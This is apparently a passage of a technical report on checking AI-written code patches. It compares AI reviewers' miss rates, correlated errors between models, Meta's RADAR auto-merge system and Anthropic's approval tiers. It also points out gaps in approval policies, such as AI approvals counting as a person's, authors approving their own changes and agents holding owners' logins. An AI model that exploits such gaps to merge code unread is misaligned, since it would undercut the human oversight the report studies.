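Yu and colleagues suggest three remedies but tested none of them. The first is to rotate reviewers so that no one handles too many of an agent's patches. This would limit repetition but send some patches to people who know the code less well. If experienced reviewers have learned which mistakes an agent tends to make, rotation would also waste that knowledge.

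They also propose auditing long runs of approvals by one reviewer. The usefulness of this check depends on how good the patches are. If 60% of patches are good, a reviewer who judges every one correctly has less than a 1% chance of approving ten in a row. If 90% are good, the chance is 35%, so a run of ten is weak evidence of careless reading. A team with a good tool would do better to have a second person re-read a random sample of approved patches.

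Their third proposal is a dashboard that shows reviewers how their approval rate has changed and what defects were later found in the code. It would give reviewers feedback they otherwise rarely get, but the defects may take months to appear, and many reviewers will have too few to show a pattern.

There is more evidence for keeping changes small, although it is indirect. Yang and colleagues cite large studies in which a smaller share of review comments were useful when changes were bigger, and developers in Singh and colleagues' experiment accepted more incorrect revisions when the code was complex. Neither finding shows what happens when a team splits a large patch into several small ones. Splitting also requires more approvals, which could make reviewing more repetitive. In Yu and colleagues' data, approval rose although the typical size of a pull request stayed the same. Even a small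 patch can be misleading, like the two-line guard in the packing-list example.

To reduce automation bias, Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the AI's review only after the reviewer has submitted their own comments, though their experiment did not test this. Reviewers would probably still examine the wider range of lines that unaided reviewers did, but they would spend time finding faults that the AI could have pointed out.

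A team can also plant known bad patches among the real ones and count how many of the planted patches reviewers approve. Researchers plant faults to study reviewers, but the experiments described here did not test whether regular planting keeps people alert. Its surest benefit is measuring the miss rate *q* in the threshold for showing a patch. The shop's manager could plant the patch that changes the delivery condition to `total > 49`, which passes both of the shop's tests. She would need to tell her developers that planted patches exist and make sure the system blocks each one from merging, even after someone approves it.

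Planted patches take up reviewers' time, and a small number of them gives only a rough estimate of the miss rate. If reviewers missed 5 out of 20, the estimate would be 25%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 47%. With the other figures from the earlier example unchanged, the threshold would then be between 0.44 and 0.74.

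## Can AI reviewers do the checking?

An AI reviewer can read every patch within minutes, and because it starts each review afresh, it does not become less careful with repetition, as a person might. Its value depends on how many wrong patches it accepts and how many correct ones it rejects. In a November 2026 test on AI-written patches, the best model rejected very few correct patches but accepted nearly half of the wrong ones.

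### How an AI reviewer works

Code Review, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, splits the work among several agents. When a developer opens a pull request, the agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different kind of fault, such as a logic error or a security weakness. A verification step then checks each suspected fault against what the code does and drops the false alarms. The service removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts them as comments on the relevant lines.

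The shop's wrong patch changes the delivery condition to `total > 49`. One agent might flag a possible fault, that some orders under 50 euros now get free delivery. The verification step would work out the delivery charge for an order of 49.50 euros, confirm the fault and pass it on for ranking.

Anthropic's documentation page *Code Review* describes a service that looks for bugs that would cause trouble in use and ignores formatting and missing tests unless a team asks it to check them. It labels each finding as important, minor or present before the change. It never approves or blocks a pull request, but a team can write its own check that blocks merges based on the number of important findings. Developers can rate each comment, and Anthropic uses the ratings to tune the reviewer.

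The performance figures come from Anthropic, which sells the service. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that 54% of the company's own pull requests now receive substantive review comments, up from 16%. Anthropic's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, but this is a weak measure of accuracy because an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it, and it leaves out every fault the service missed. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15–25 on average.

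### How many known bugs do AI reviewers find?

A "lights-off" software factory would have AI both write and review code, with little or no human supervision. To test whether AI reviewers are good enough for that, Yang and colleagues built a benchmark of 1,800 pull requests that each contained a known bug. They took 1,000 from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private codebases at one company. Human reviewers had caught about half of the open-source bugs before the merge, and the rest were merged and fixed later.

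Each AI reviewer was given the code as it stood at the time and was not told that it contained a bug. It succeeded if one of its first five comments described the known bug. Claude Opus 5 did best on the open-source cases, finding 71.9% of the bugs at an average cost of $2.97 per review. It found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Claude Opus 4.6, which was about five months older, found 47.7% overall.

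The benchmark does not count false alarms. Opus 5 wrote about six comments per pull request, and Yang and colleagues checked only whether any of them matched the known bug. The other comments may or may not have been useful, so the results don't measure how much work a developer would have sorting through them.

Bug detection fell by up to 25.5% on the private codebases. Only 22.8% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, compared with 46.1% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained about a fifth of the gap. Some of the rest may be because the models could have seen the public projects and their later fixes in training, but not the private code.

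Yang and colleagues compared the cases to see what made a bug hard to find, allowing for other differences. The odds of detection were 2.6 times as high for bugs visible in the changed lines as for bugs that required knowledge of other files, the project or the running program. Reviewers did worse on large changes and on those that mixed several kinds of file, such as code, tests and configuration. They also missed less severe bugs more often. The programming language and the size of the codebase made no clear difference.

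The most important result for repair tools is that the odds of detection in bug-fixing changes were about half those in new features. Yang and colleagues suggest that reviewers concentrate on whether a fix works and give less attention to what else it might break. The guard on the shop's packing list is hard to judge because it is a bug fix and because the evidence that it is wrong is in the checkout code, which the patch does not touch.

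The AI reviewers opened the faulty file in 95.6% of runs and commented on it in 80.2%, but identified the bug in only 56.2%. Most of their steps were reading or searching, and only 8% ran code. In one case from Selenium, a tool for testing websites, every model approved a faulty condition because a code comment and the pull request description both stated that it worked as intended. Repair tools often write the description as well as the patch, so if a tool misdiagnoses a fault, its description could mislead the AI reviewer.

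People and AI reviewers together would have caught 82.1% of the open-source bugs, but this figure depends heavily on how the researchers chose the cases. They selected the bugs so that people had caught half of them, then added the 64.2% of the other half that Opus 5 found. The figure also assumes that people would review just as well with an AI reviewer beside them, which the experiment by Tufano and colleagues gives some reason to doubt. Still, people and AI reviewers seem to have different strengths. People were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and the AI reviewers were better at finding severe bugs.

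### Plausible but wrong patches

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* by Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) directly tests whether an AI reviewer can decide if a patch is fit to merge, which a benchmark of known bugs does not show. The researchers took 90 patches that AI agents had written for Django, a framework for building websites. All 90 had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly by running the stronger SWE-ABS tests.

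Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. They could read the issue and the code, run the program and write their own tests, but had no internet access. Their instructions were to reject a patch only if it left a requirement unmet or had a functional defect that mattered. Unreadable verdicts count as rejections in the table.

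| Model and effort | Wrong patches passed (of 55) | Correct patches rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, low | 37 (67%) | 2 | 4.4 cents |
| Opus, medium | 26 (47%) | 2 | 9.5 cents |
| Opus, high | 25 (45%) | 2 | 12.0 cents |
| Sonnet, low | 36 (65%) | 2 | 2.3 cents |
| Sonnet, medium | 33 (60%) | 3 | 2.7 cents |
| Sonnet, high | 27 (49%) | 3 | 4.7 cents |
| Haiku, low | 43 (78%) | 2 | 0.2 cents |
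| Haiku, medium | 35 (64%) | 7 | 0.4 cents |
| Haiku, high | 28 (51%) | 4 | 0.8 cents |

Every model caught more wrong patches at higher effort, but Opus barely improved beyond medium. At low effort, Opus passed 18 of the 90 patches without any recorded reasoning, and 6 of those were wrong.

The share of passed patches that are correct depends on how many of the incoming patches are correct. If one incoming patch in six is wrong, as among the Django patches that pass the benchmark's tests, 91% of the patches that Opus passes at high effort are correct, compared with 83% without a reviewer. If half the incoming patches are wrong, only 67.5% of the passed ones are correct, well below the illustrative threshold of 0.83 for accepting a patch. A team with a weak repair tool therefore can't make its patches safe to merge just by adding this reviewer.

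Across all settings, the models passed wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews the written feedback described the defect that the stronger test checks for. A team might therefore do better by reading the feedback than by relying on the verdict. Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and raised a specific concern about the program's behaviour in another 16, leaving 9 with no such warning. But Shen and colleagues did not count similar concerns in the reviews of correct patches that passed, so nobody knows how many extra false alarms this approach would cause.

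The models rejected correct patches 27 times. In 18 of those reviews, the main complaint was a real defect that the project's official fix also has, and in 5 it was a real defect outside the scope of the issue. Only one complaint described a defect that did not exist. These rejections would still delay usable patches. If one patch in six is wrong, roughly a third of the patches that Opus rejects at high effort would be correct, so a person should look at a rejected patch before anyone discards it. The estimate is rough because it is based on two wrong rejections.

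The models may be better than the table suggests, because some of the "wrong" patches may be acceptable. A later check found that the issue clearly required the behaviour in the failing test for only 6 of the 55 "wrong" patches, and did not require it for 32. Opus at medium or high effort accepted one of the 6. But Opus 5.5 did this check, and six patches are too few for a reliable error rate. The researchers also changed 11 of the 90 labels after they had the results, though their main conclusions were the same with the original labels.

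Opus could reproduce many of Django's public fixes from memory, but this did not help it catch wrong patches. At high effort, it passed 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it fully remembered, compared with 31% for the others. Shen and colleagues suggest that the model may compare a patch with the fix it remembers instead of checking it against the issue. Two of the three researchers are involved with Trust My Bot, a product that uses an AI reviewer to block merges, but their finding that no setting was a strong gate does not favour the product.

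### Giving the reviewer a rubric

Agreeing beforehand on what a correct fix must do can make review more reliable. For *Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025), three researchers at Google each wrote their own requirements for five bugs and judged 52 patches against them. Their agreement was low, at 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When two of them used the same requirements, agreement rose to between 0.53 and 0.84.

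Shi and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a rubric for each bug, based on the bug report and the known correct fix. The rubric gave the cause, the requirements for a fix, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable solutions. Two developers edited each draft once, and the model used the edited rubric to judge every patch for that bug. The developers changed 44 of the 50 drafts, mostly by deleting requirements that a correct fix did not need to meet.

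The evaluation covered 115 patches for 48 bugs that Google's sanitizers had found. All the patches passed the test that reproduced the bug, but human raters judged only 44 valid. With the human-edited rubrics, the AI judge accepted 41 of those 44, along with 22 of the 71 invalid patches. With the unedited drafts, it accepted about 29 valid patches and 19 invalid ones. Human editing therefore led the judge to reject fewer good patches that differed from the known fix, but did not help it catch bad ones.

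The judge often made mistakes on patches that people also found hard. The human raters had at first disagreed on 14 of the 22 invalid patches the judge accepted. Its agreement with the raters' final decisions was 0.57 over all the patches and 0.75 over the 81 on which the raters had agreed from the start.

Each rubric starts from a known correct fix, so the method suits a company comparing versions of its repair tool on old bugs. It would have to be adapted for a new bug, which has no known fix. Google's patch filter has a model write the specification for a new bug without seeing a fix, but a developer could write the requirements instead. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) cites an industrial trial in which developers adopted 90.9% more of an AI reviewer's suggestions when it worked from human-written specifications. The higher adoption doesn't show that the reviewer missed fewer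 faults.

### Why a second AI reviewer may add little

A team could add a second AI reviewer to catch faults the first one misses. Suppose each reviewer misses 20% of bad patches. If their misses are independent, only 4% of bad patches will get past both (0.2 × 0.2). If they have the same blind spots, 20% will still get past both.

Real pairs fall somewhere in between. If each reviewer misses a share *m* of the bad patches and their misses have a correlation of *ρ*, the share that both miss is

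*m*² + *ρm*(1 − *m*)

With *m* = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 gives a joint miss rate of 12%, which is three times the rate for independent reviewers.

The Claude test allows an estimate of the correlation between misses for one pair of models. Opus at medium effort passed 26 of the 55 wrong patches, and Haiku at high effort passed 28. If their misses had been independent, both would have passed about 13 of the same patches, but they both passed 21. That is a correlation of about 0.57. With that correlation, two reviewers that each miss 20% of wrong patches would both miss about 13%. Adding Haiku to Opus would have caught 5 more wrong patches, but blocking every patch that either model rejected would have raised the number of blocked correct patches from 2 to at least 4. Because the labels are in doubt, some of the 21 patches may be correct, in which case both models were right to pass them.

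AI reviewers can miss the same faulty patches because some are hard for anyone to judge, or because the models learned similar things. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of the second cause. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer more often than chance would explain, especially if they came from the same developer or used the same underlying design. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, so improving the reviewers won't necessarily make them more independent.

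Mixing models from different developers may help, but the evidence is inconsistent. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, all written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. However, the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Neither Claude nor GPT-5.4 found 65 of the errors, whereas about 54 would be expected to escape both if the two models missed errors independently. All the material was in Korean, and the study used an automatic matching method, not checked by hand, to decide which errors each review had found.

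Other tests found little or no benefit from combining reviews. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), pairing Claude Haiku 4.5 with a second model lowered overall accuracy, because the second model found mostly the same bugs and added its own false alarms. In 19 of the 150 samples, none of the five models tested found anything. Yang and colleagues raised GPT-5.6 Sol's detection rate from about 57% to 61% by combining three of its reviews, while three reviews by different models reached 60%. Both arrangements cost more than three times as much as a single review. Asking a single reviewer for a more comprehensive list raised the rate to 63% and cost slightly less.

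A check that does not rely on a model's judgement can catch errors that several models miss. *The Specification as Quality Gate* argues this for requirements that software can check automatically. It also warns that tests written by a model tend to repeat the errors of the model that wrote the code. For the packing list, the earlier test of a saved-card purchase would probably be more useful than a third AI reviewer.

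### More work for maintainers

AI review can also increase the number of changes people have to handle. GitHub introduced its Copilot reviewer in February 2025. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers of Python projects who began working with the Copilot reviewer and 1,902 who did not, over two years. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests than expected from the comparison group, with about 14% more review comments on each.

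One explanation is that quick, predictable feedback encourages people to contribute. Submissions from people jumped in the first month but later fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from bots kept rising. When Copilot reviewed pull requests, those from people merged slightly faster and those from bots merged more slowly. Most of these bots followed fixed rules for tasks such as routine maintenance, so the result may not apply to AI repair agents.

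Xu and colleagues counted pull requests and comments but not hours, and a maintainer might spend less time on each request after Copilot has reviewed it. Maintainers also chose whether to adopt the AI reviewer, and some may have done so because they expected more work. A company that runs its own repair tool has more control over this problem than an open-source project because it can limit how many patches the tool submits.

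### Which checks can AI review replace?

AI review can do much of the first search for bugs visible in the changed lines. It costs a few dollars or less in these tests, and it finds many bugs that human reviewers have let through. A person then has to deal with the findings, but starts with a list of possible bugs.

AI review can also replace the human reader for small changes that would do little harm if they were wrong, such as corrections to the shop's help pages. Yang and colleagues similarly support review without people only for narrow, low-consequence changes. Meta already uses AI review to approve some merges.

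For other patches, an AI reviewer's approval is not enough to justify merging without human review. It should not replace the tests either, since AI reviewers seldom run the code and tests check the same behaviour every time. Human review is needed most when the intended behaviour is unclear from the issue, as with the missing addresses on the packing list.

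## Which patches may be merged without a person reading them?

A team should merge a patch unread only when reading it would take more time than it saved. Meta and Anthropic already do this for some changes. Both report good results, but neither reports a comparison of similar changes with and without a human reader.

### When reading pays

Let *d* be the chance that a patch is still defective after passing every automatic check. A reviewer who misses a share *q* of defects catches the other 1 − *q*, and each one caught avoids a loss *L*. Reading takes time *r*, so it pays when

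*d*(1 − *q*)*L* > *r*

Dividing both sides by (1 − *q*)*L* gives the threshold:

*d* > *r* / ((1 − *q*)*L*)

In the earlier illustrative example, the reviewer catches 90% of defects, each missed defect takes 600 minutes to deal with, and reading a patch takes 15 minutes. Reading a patch saves time on average when its chance of having a defect is above 15/(0.9 × 600), or about 2.8%.

A less effective reviewer raises this threshold, because each reading prevents less harm. But poor reviewing does not make a patch safer to merge. The threshold for accepting a patch was a 0.83 chance that it is correct, so a patch with more than a 17% chance of a defect is not worth merging unread at all. Combining this with the threshold for showing a patch gives three ranges:

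| Share of defects caught | Merge unread | Have someone read it | Discard it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | below 2.8% | 2.8% to 58% | above 58% |
| 50% | below 5% | 5% to 25% | above 25% |
| 25% | below 10% | 10% to 18% | above 18% |

If reviewers caught fewer than 15% of defects, the middle range, in which a person reads the patch, would disappear. The team would do best to merge patches with less than a 17% chance of a defect and discard the rest.

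The threshold also depends on how much damage a faulty patch could do. If a fault in the checkout wasted 100 hours instead of ten, reading the patch would be worthwhile once the chance of a defect reached 0.28%. A correction to a help page might take two minutes to read and waste half an hour if it were wrong, which puts the threshold at 7.4%.

To use the rule, a team needs to know how often a given type of patch fails. If it has merged *n* patches of one type without a defect, the true defect rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/*n*. The team would need about 108 clean merges to be fairly sure that the rate was below 2.8%, and about 1,080 for the checkout's 0.28%. These figures hold only if someone would have noticed every defect. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues confirmed follow-up fixes for 4.5% of agents' merged pull requests in early 2025, so a team should look for narrow types of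 patch with a better record than average.

### How Meta's RADAR works

*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), a system that automatically approves and merges low-risk changes and sends the rest to people. Over the previous year, changes per developer had risen by 51%, and AI agents accounted for more than 80% of the increase. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

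Some of the changes come from RACER, an AI tool that works from runbooks. A runbook is a prepared prompt for one type of task, such as removing unused code or fixing warnings from a style checker. About 3,000 of RACER's changes were reaching the shared code each week, 59% of them without human revisions.

Suppose that a program ignores the error when an email fails to send, so nobody can find out why. A runbook tells RACER to record such errors, and RACER writes a patch that adds one line to the program's log. The patch then goes through these steps:

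1. RADAR identifies the source. If a fixed script had made the edit, one approval of the script would have covered all its changes. Because an AI model wrote this patch, it needs a review of its own.
2. RADAR checks the runbook's record over the past 60 days. The runbook must have caused no incidents, had few reverts and few rejections by people, and produced enough merged changes for the record to mean something.
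3. RADAR applies a daily cap, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes depending on the runbook.
4. RADAR looks for exclusions. It does not merge changes to open-source code, to code covered by Sarbanes-Oxley controls or to code that requires extra reviews. Meta also permanently blocks runbooks that have caused incidents or that target sensitive areas, and excludes those with words such as "test" in their names.
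5. A model gives the patch a risk score, mainly an estimate of how likely it is to cause an incident. The patch must rank among the safest 20% of changes, or the safest 50% if the runbook is on a list of sources with strong safety records.
6. An AI reviewer reads the code. It approves the patch only if every part fits a safe category, such as added logging, and its confidence is at least 8 out of 10. A suspected bug, security weakness or large structural change rules out approval.
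7. RADAR waits for a set period, during which a person can still reject the patch, and then merges it.

If the patch fails a check, a person reviews it. For example, if RACER had also made the program resend the email after a failure, the AI reviewer should detect that the patch changes the program's behavior, which needs more justification than a log entry.

The record is kept separately for each runbook, so identical patches from two runbooks can be treated differently. This is sensible because a runbook whose patches developers keep reverting probably has a problem that the AI reviewer is missing.

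The limit is stricter for changes written by people. By default, only the safest 5% qualify, and the author must have a suitable role and belong to a team with engineers on call. A change that qualifies can be merged immediately and read by a person afterwards. If it also meets stricter criteria, nobody has to read it. The author can always choose to wait for a human reviewer.

Organisations within Meta can set their own thresholds. One has relaxed the risk limit for bots' changes so far that it effectively relies on the AI reviewer. That is a weak arrangement if the reviewer makes mistakes like those in the Django test, where the best model passed nearly half of the wrong patches.

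Another weakness is that the list of safe categories includes "defensive programming additions", and the faulty guard on the shop's packing list looks like one. RADAR's reviewer also has instructions to reject logic errors and changes to business logic that need human judgement, so it might still reject the guard, but only if it also read the checkout code.

### RADAR's results

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720 of them. At its peak, it reviewed 25,000 a day. Developers reverted its changes at one third the rate of other changes, and its changes caused incidents at one fiftieth the rate. The median review time was 35% lower than for changes that people reviewed.

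The comparison does not show that merging without a human reader is safer, or equally safe. RADAR selects changes that are unlikely to fail and leaves the difficult ones to people. In the example Adams and colleagues use to illustrate the risk score, the riskiest 10% of changes include 60% of those that cause incidents. Incidents would then be more than 13 times as common in that tenth as in the rest, even if nobody reviewed anything. The exclusions and the runbooks' records would widen the gap. For this reason, Adams and colleagues accept that their results are not causal.

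The two rates are also calculated from all the changes RADAR reviewed, including those it rejected. If every revert and incident came from the changes it merged, the rates per merged change would be 1.6 times as high. With the comparison rates unchanged, reverts would occur at about half the usual rate and incidents at about one thirtieth, which would still be good results.

The 2.8% rule requires an actual defect rate, but Meta published only ratios. On Microsoft's .NET project, developers reverted about 0.8% of merged pull requests that Copilot had not written. If Meta's ordinary rate were similar, a third of it would be about 0.3%, far below 2.8%. But reverts miss many defects, as the .NET decoding function showed, so the true defect rate could be several times higher.

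Experts at Meta examined all of RADAR's incidents. According to the paper, none was "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means the experts thought a reviewer would have missed every one. If they were right, reading those changes would have been wasted effort. But they judged in hindsight, and their judgement does not cover the less serious faults that never became incidents.

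Meta also loosened the risk threshold from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not decline. They report that RADAR approved 60.3% of eligible changes afterwards but do not give the earlier figure. The revert and incident rates are given for all reviewed changes together, not separately for the periods before and after, so readers can't tell from these figures what effect the looser threshold had.

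A randomized trial would give a better answer. Meta could take changes that RADAR was about to merge, send a random half to human reviewers and count the faults they found. Incidents may be too rare for a useful comparison, but the fault count would give an estimate of *d*(1 − *q*), the quantity needed to apply the rule.

### The Claude Code team's approval tiers

Anthropic's Claude Code team also sorts changes by risk. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) describes a process in which Claude writes about 90% of the code and does most of the reading. Before opening a pull request, Claude runs the tests, and a second agent reviews the change without seeing the first agent's working. Every pull request then goes through automated checks, an AI code review and a separate security review. Unresolved findings from either review block the merge.

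A classifier then reads the change and decides whether it needs approval from zero, one or two people. Changes to some files need a person's approval whatever the classifier decides. *Claude Reviewing Claude* (2026), a commentary by a developer who blogs as paddo, lists among these files billing code, the program that installs updates and the files that control the automated checks. The last group matters because a faulty change there could switch off the other protections. An agent's approval never counts as a person's.

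The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved. That person may be the author, so "one human in the loop" doesn't guarantee an independent reader. The team tracks how many people approve each pull request and how long it waits for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because the time saved on reading is lost if people spend it repairing damage. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes the aim similarly, as reducing manual review without increasing regressions or incidents.

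From June to September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share the team had to revert fell by more than 40%. The number of reverts probably changed little. If merges exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, reverts would rise by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2). Any strain reverts put on users and on-call engineers may therefore be about the same, although each change is less likely to fail.

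This is encouraging, but the figure combines changes that nobody read with changes that one or two people approved. Better models or a growing proportion of easy changes could also have reduced the share of changes that were reverted. As paddo points out, every AI reviewer is Claude, so a fault Claude tends to miss could pass several checks.

The programmer Simon Willison writes in his notes on a conversation with the team that critical changes still received manual review, while automated review increasingly covered the product's "outer layers". Clinton, in *How Anthropic secures its AI-native software development lifecycle*, describes the company's engineers as "owning final approval", which is hard to reconcile with merging some patches without a person reading them. Different teams at Anthropic may follow different rules, or engineers may be responsible for the approval process without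 reading every patch.

### Gaps in an approval policy

In November 2026, Anthropic began offering similar controls to customers through Claude Ship, whose agents can review, fix and approve changes. Kobie (2026), in *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents*, reports the company's warning that the service may miss bugs and security flaws. Customers write their acceptance rule in a policy file. Using the format in Anthropic's *Claude Approvals*, the online shop's file might include these two rules:

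```yaml
rules:
  - purpose: "Prices and payments need two people."
    paths: ["pricing/**", "payments/**"]
    verdict: { claude: comments, seats: 2 }
  - purpose: "Help pages need nobody."
    paths: ["help/**"]
    verdict: { claude: approves, seats: 0 }
```

The `seats` value is the number of people who must approve. Claude may approve changes to the help pages but not to prices or payments. If a patch touches both kinds of file, the stricter rule applies. A rule can also depend on the size of the change, who opened it or a model's estimate of its risk. In observe mode, the system reports the policy's decisions without enforcing them, so the manager could compare them with her own before relying on the policy.

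These rules let through more than one might expect. The author of a price change can count as one of its two reviewers, leaving only one independent reader. Claude can approve a help-page patch that neither a person nor an AI has reviewed, because giving Claude permission to approve does not start a review. The policy does not block any merges until someone makes the check compulsory in GitHub.

A team can create another gap by letting the Copilot reviewer's approvals count toward the required number in GitHub's settings. The feature is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). In *Copilot darf jetzt Pull Requests freigeben*, Cornelißen (2026) advises teams to consult someone outside the development team before turning it on, since it affects the principle that a second person checks each change.

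A team that wants a person's approval has to require it explicitly. Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop* recommends giving every part of the code a human owner and requiring that owner's approval. A new edit should cancel earlier approvals, and nobody should be able to bypass the rule. Owners must also keep their login details away from agents, which would have prevented the ambiguous approvals at Bashi AI.

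### Staged release and rollback

A team can also reduce the harm from a bad patch by releasing it gradually. The Claude Code team first puts a change in a merge queue, which repeats the checks on the latest version of the code, because two patches that work separately may fail together. The new code is then put behind a feature flag, so the team can turn it off without another release. Anthropic's employees use it first, followed by users who have chosen the latest version, and later by those on the stable version. The author and the engineer on call watch for problems and can turn off the flag, write a fix or revert the change.

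Staged release lowers *L* in the rule for reading. Suppose the first stage reveals a share *h* of defects, by which time each has done a fraction *s* of the harm it would do in a full release. The average loss per defect falls to

*L*(*hs* + 1 − *h*)

If 80% of defects are found in the first stage, after causing 5% of the harm they otherwise would, the average loss falls from 600 minutes to 144. With a reviewer who catches 90% of defects, reading the patch then saves time overall only when the chance of a defect is above 11.6%. If only 20% of defects are found in the first stage, the average loss falls from 600 minutes to 486, and the threshold is only 3.4%.

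Staged release is therefore a good substitute for reading when faults are easy to see. The original packing-list crash would show up on the first morning. With the guard in place, the shop would learn of the missing orders only when customers complained. The fault in the `total > 49` patch is even harder to detect, because few customers report getting free delivery by mistake.

The shop could detect such faults by measuring results as well as crashes. An alert that compared the number of paid orders with the number of lines on the packing list would catch the guard within a day. But someone has to think of the right measure in advance, and a team that knew exactly what could go wrong could often write a test for it.

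Some patches are unsuited to gradual release. Holding back a security fix from most users leaves them exposed, and turning off a feature flag does not restore data the patch deleted or recall emails it sent.

Even a company with all these layers can miss a fault for some time. The cloud company Tenki quotes Anthropic's account of a Claude Code bug that passed "multiple human and automated code reviews", several kinds of tests, and use by Anthropic's staff. Another faulty change, which lowered scores on Anthropic's evaluations by 3%, stayed in the product for four days before Anthropic reverted it. The first case is also evidence that human review is not a complete safeguard, since people had read that change.

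### The case for reading every patch

There are good reasons to have a person read every patch, even those that look safe. The rule uses an average loss, which rare disasters can dominate. Suppose one routine patch in 10,000 opens a security hole that causes a 10,000-hour loss. The average loss is then one hour per patch, so a 15-minute reading would save time on average if reviewers caught more than a quarter of such holes. The team could not rule out this level of risk from its record until it had merged about 30,000 similar patches without a disaster. Someone trying to get harmful code past the checks would also have a reason to make it look like routine maintenance.

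Reading patches also keeps people familiar with the code. Wang describes code review as having two jobs: finding faults and building shared understanding. Yet InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports the Claude Code team as saying that nobody keeps a complete mental model of its codebase. The fewer patches people read, the harder it may be for them to judge the risky ones or repair the program in an emergency. Adams and colleagues consider the loss of shared knowledge acceptable at Meta for now, because RADAR's changes differ from those people usually review, but they warn that this may no longer hold as RADAR handles more.

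The rule can include this benefit. If reading a patch teaches the reviewer something worth *b* minutes of later work, reading pays when

*d*(1 − *q*)*L* + *b* > *r*

With *b* = 5, the original threshold falls from 2.8% to 1.9%. If *b* is at least 15, reading the patch is worthwhile however safe it is. The value could easily be that high for a patch to the checkout, but a reviewer learns little from the fortieth patch that adds a log entry.

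Reading every patch also takes less of the time saved than it may seem. If a correct patch saves two hours, 15 minutes of reading uses up an eighth of that. A team with too many patches to read could set its repair tool to write fewer, cutting first the ones that take more time to read than they save. It would lose some cosmetic fixes and keep most of the benefit. A rule that a person reads every patch is also easier to enforce, because it does not depend on a risk score being right.

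The main objection to requiring people to read patches is that they may not read them carefully. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that Claude Code's users approved 93% of its requests for permission to run commands or change files, and that people stop paying close attention over time. Those requests are much shorter than patches, but a reviewer who sees dozens of safe patches a day might behave the same way.

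Suppose a shop has five hours a week for review and receives 60 patches. Fifty are routine, with a 1% chance of a defect each, and ten are risky, with a 20% chance each. Together, the 60 patches contain 2.5 defects on average. Reading all of them leaves five minutes for each. If that lowers the catch rate to 50%, reviewers find 1.25 defects. If they instead spend 15 minutes on each of the ten risky patches and ten randomly chosen routine ones, and catch 90% of the defects in those, they find 1.89. This result depends on the shop being able to tell which patches are risky. If the 20 patches it read were no riskier than the rest, reviewers would find only 0.75 defects, and the shop would do better to read all 60.

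Human review also delays fixes. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, uses data from 655 firms to argue that review now limits how fast they can produce software. If a correct patch waits a week for review, the fault remains for that week, which matters most for security flaws and crashes.

A team with enough time to read every patch properly has little reason to stop doing so, except for trivial changes. A team without that time should read every patch to code where a fault would be expensive or hard to see, such as payments, logins and the shop's checkout. It can read a random sample of the rest. The shop's manager might pick one help-page patch in ten to be read. About 40 sampled patches in a row without a defect would suggest that the defect rate was below the 7.4% threshold. If she found several bad ones, she could make human approval compulsory again.

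## How should developers' decisions improve the tool?

Developers' decisions to accept, edit or reject patches are evidence of how well the repair tool works. Their team can use this evidence to correct the current patch, change the tool's written instructions, adjust the filters that determine which patches developers see, or retrain the model. But the evidence is easy to misread, because a developer may reject a good patch when someone has already fixed the fault, or accept a bad one because it looks right.

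### What each signal measures

The times and costs in this table are rough estimates.

| Signal | What it measures | When it arrives | Extra work for the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Whether the developer wanted this patch at this moment | Minutes to days | None |
| Stated reason | What went wrong, and where in the process | With the decision | About a minute |
| Edits before merging | What a nearly correct patch lacked | Hours to days | None, since she has to make them anyway |
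| Revert or later fix | A fault that somebody noticed and traced to the patch | Days to months | A few minutes to link it to the patch |
| Incident | A fault that did serious harm | Minutes to months | Little beyond the investigation the team needs anyway |

Developers accept or reject suggestions often, but their decisions depend on more than the code. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) tried to predict whether programmers would accept the short suggestions that GitHub's Copilot shows as they type. For 21 programmers, they also knew what each had been doing at the time, such as thinking or reading documentation. Their predictions were right 62% of the time without that information and 84% of the time with it.

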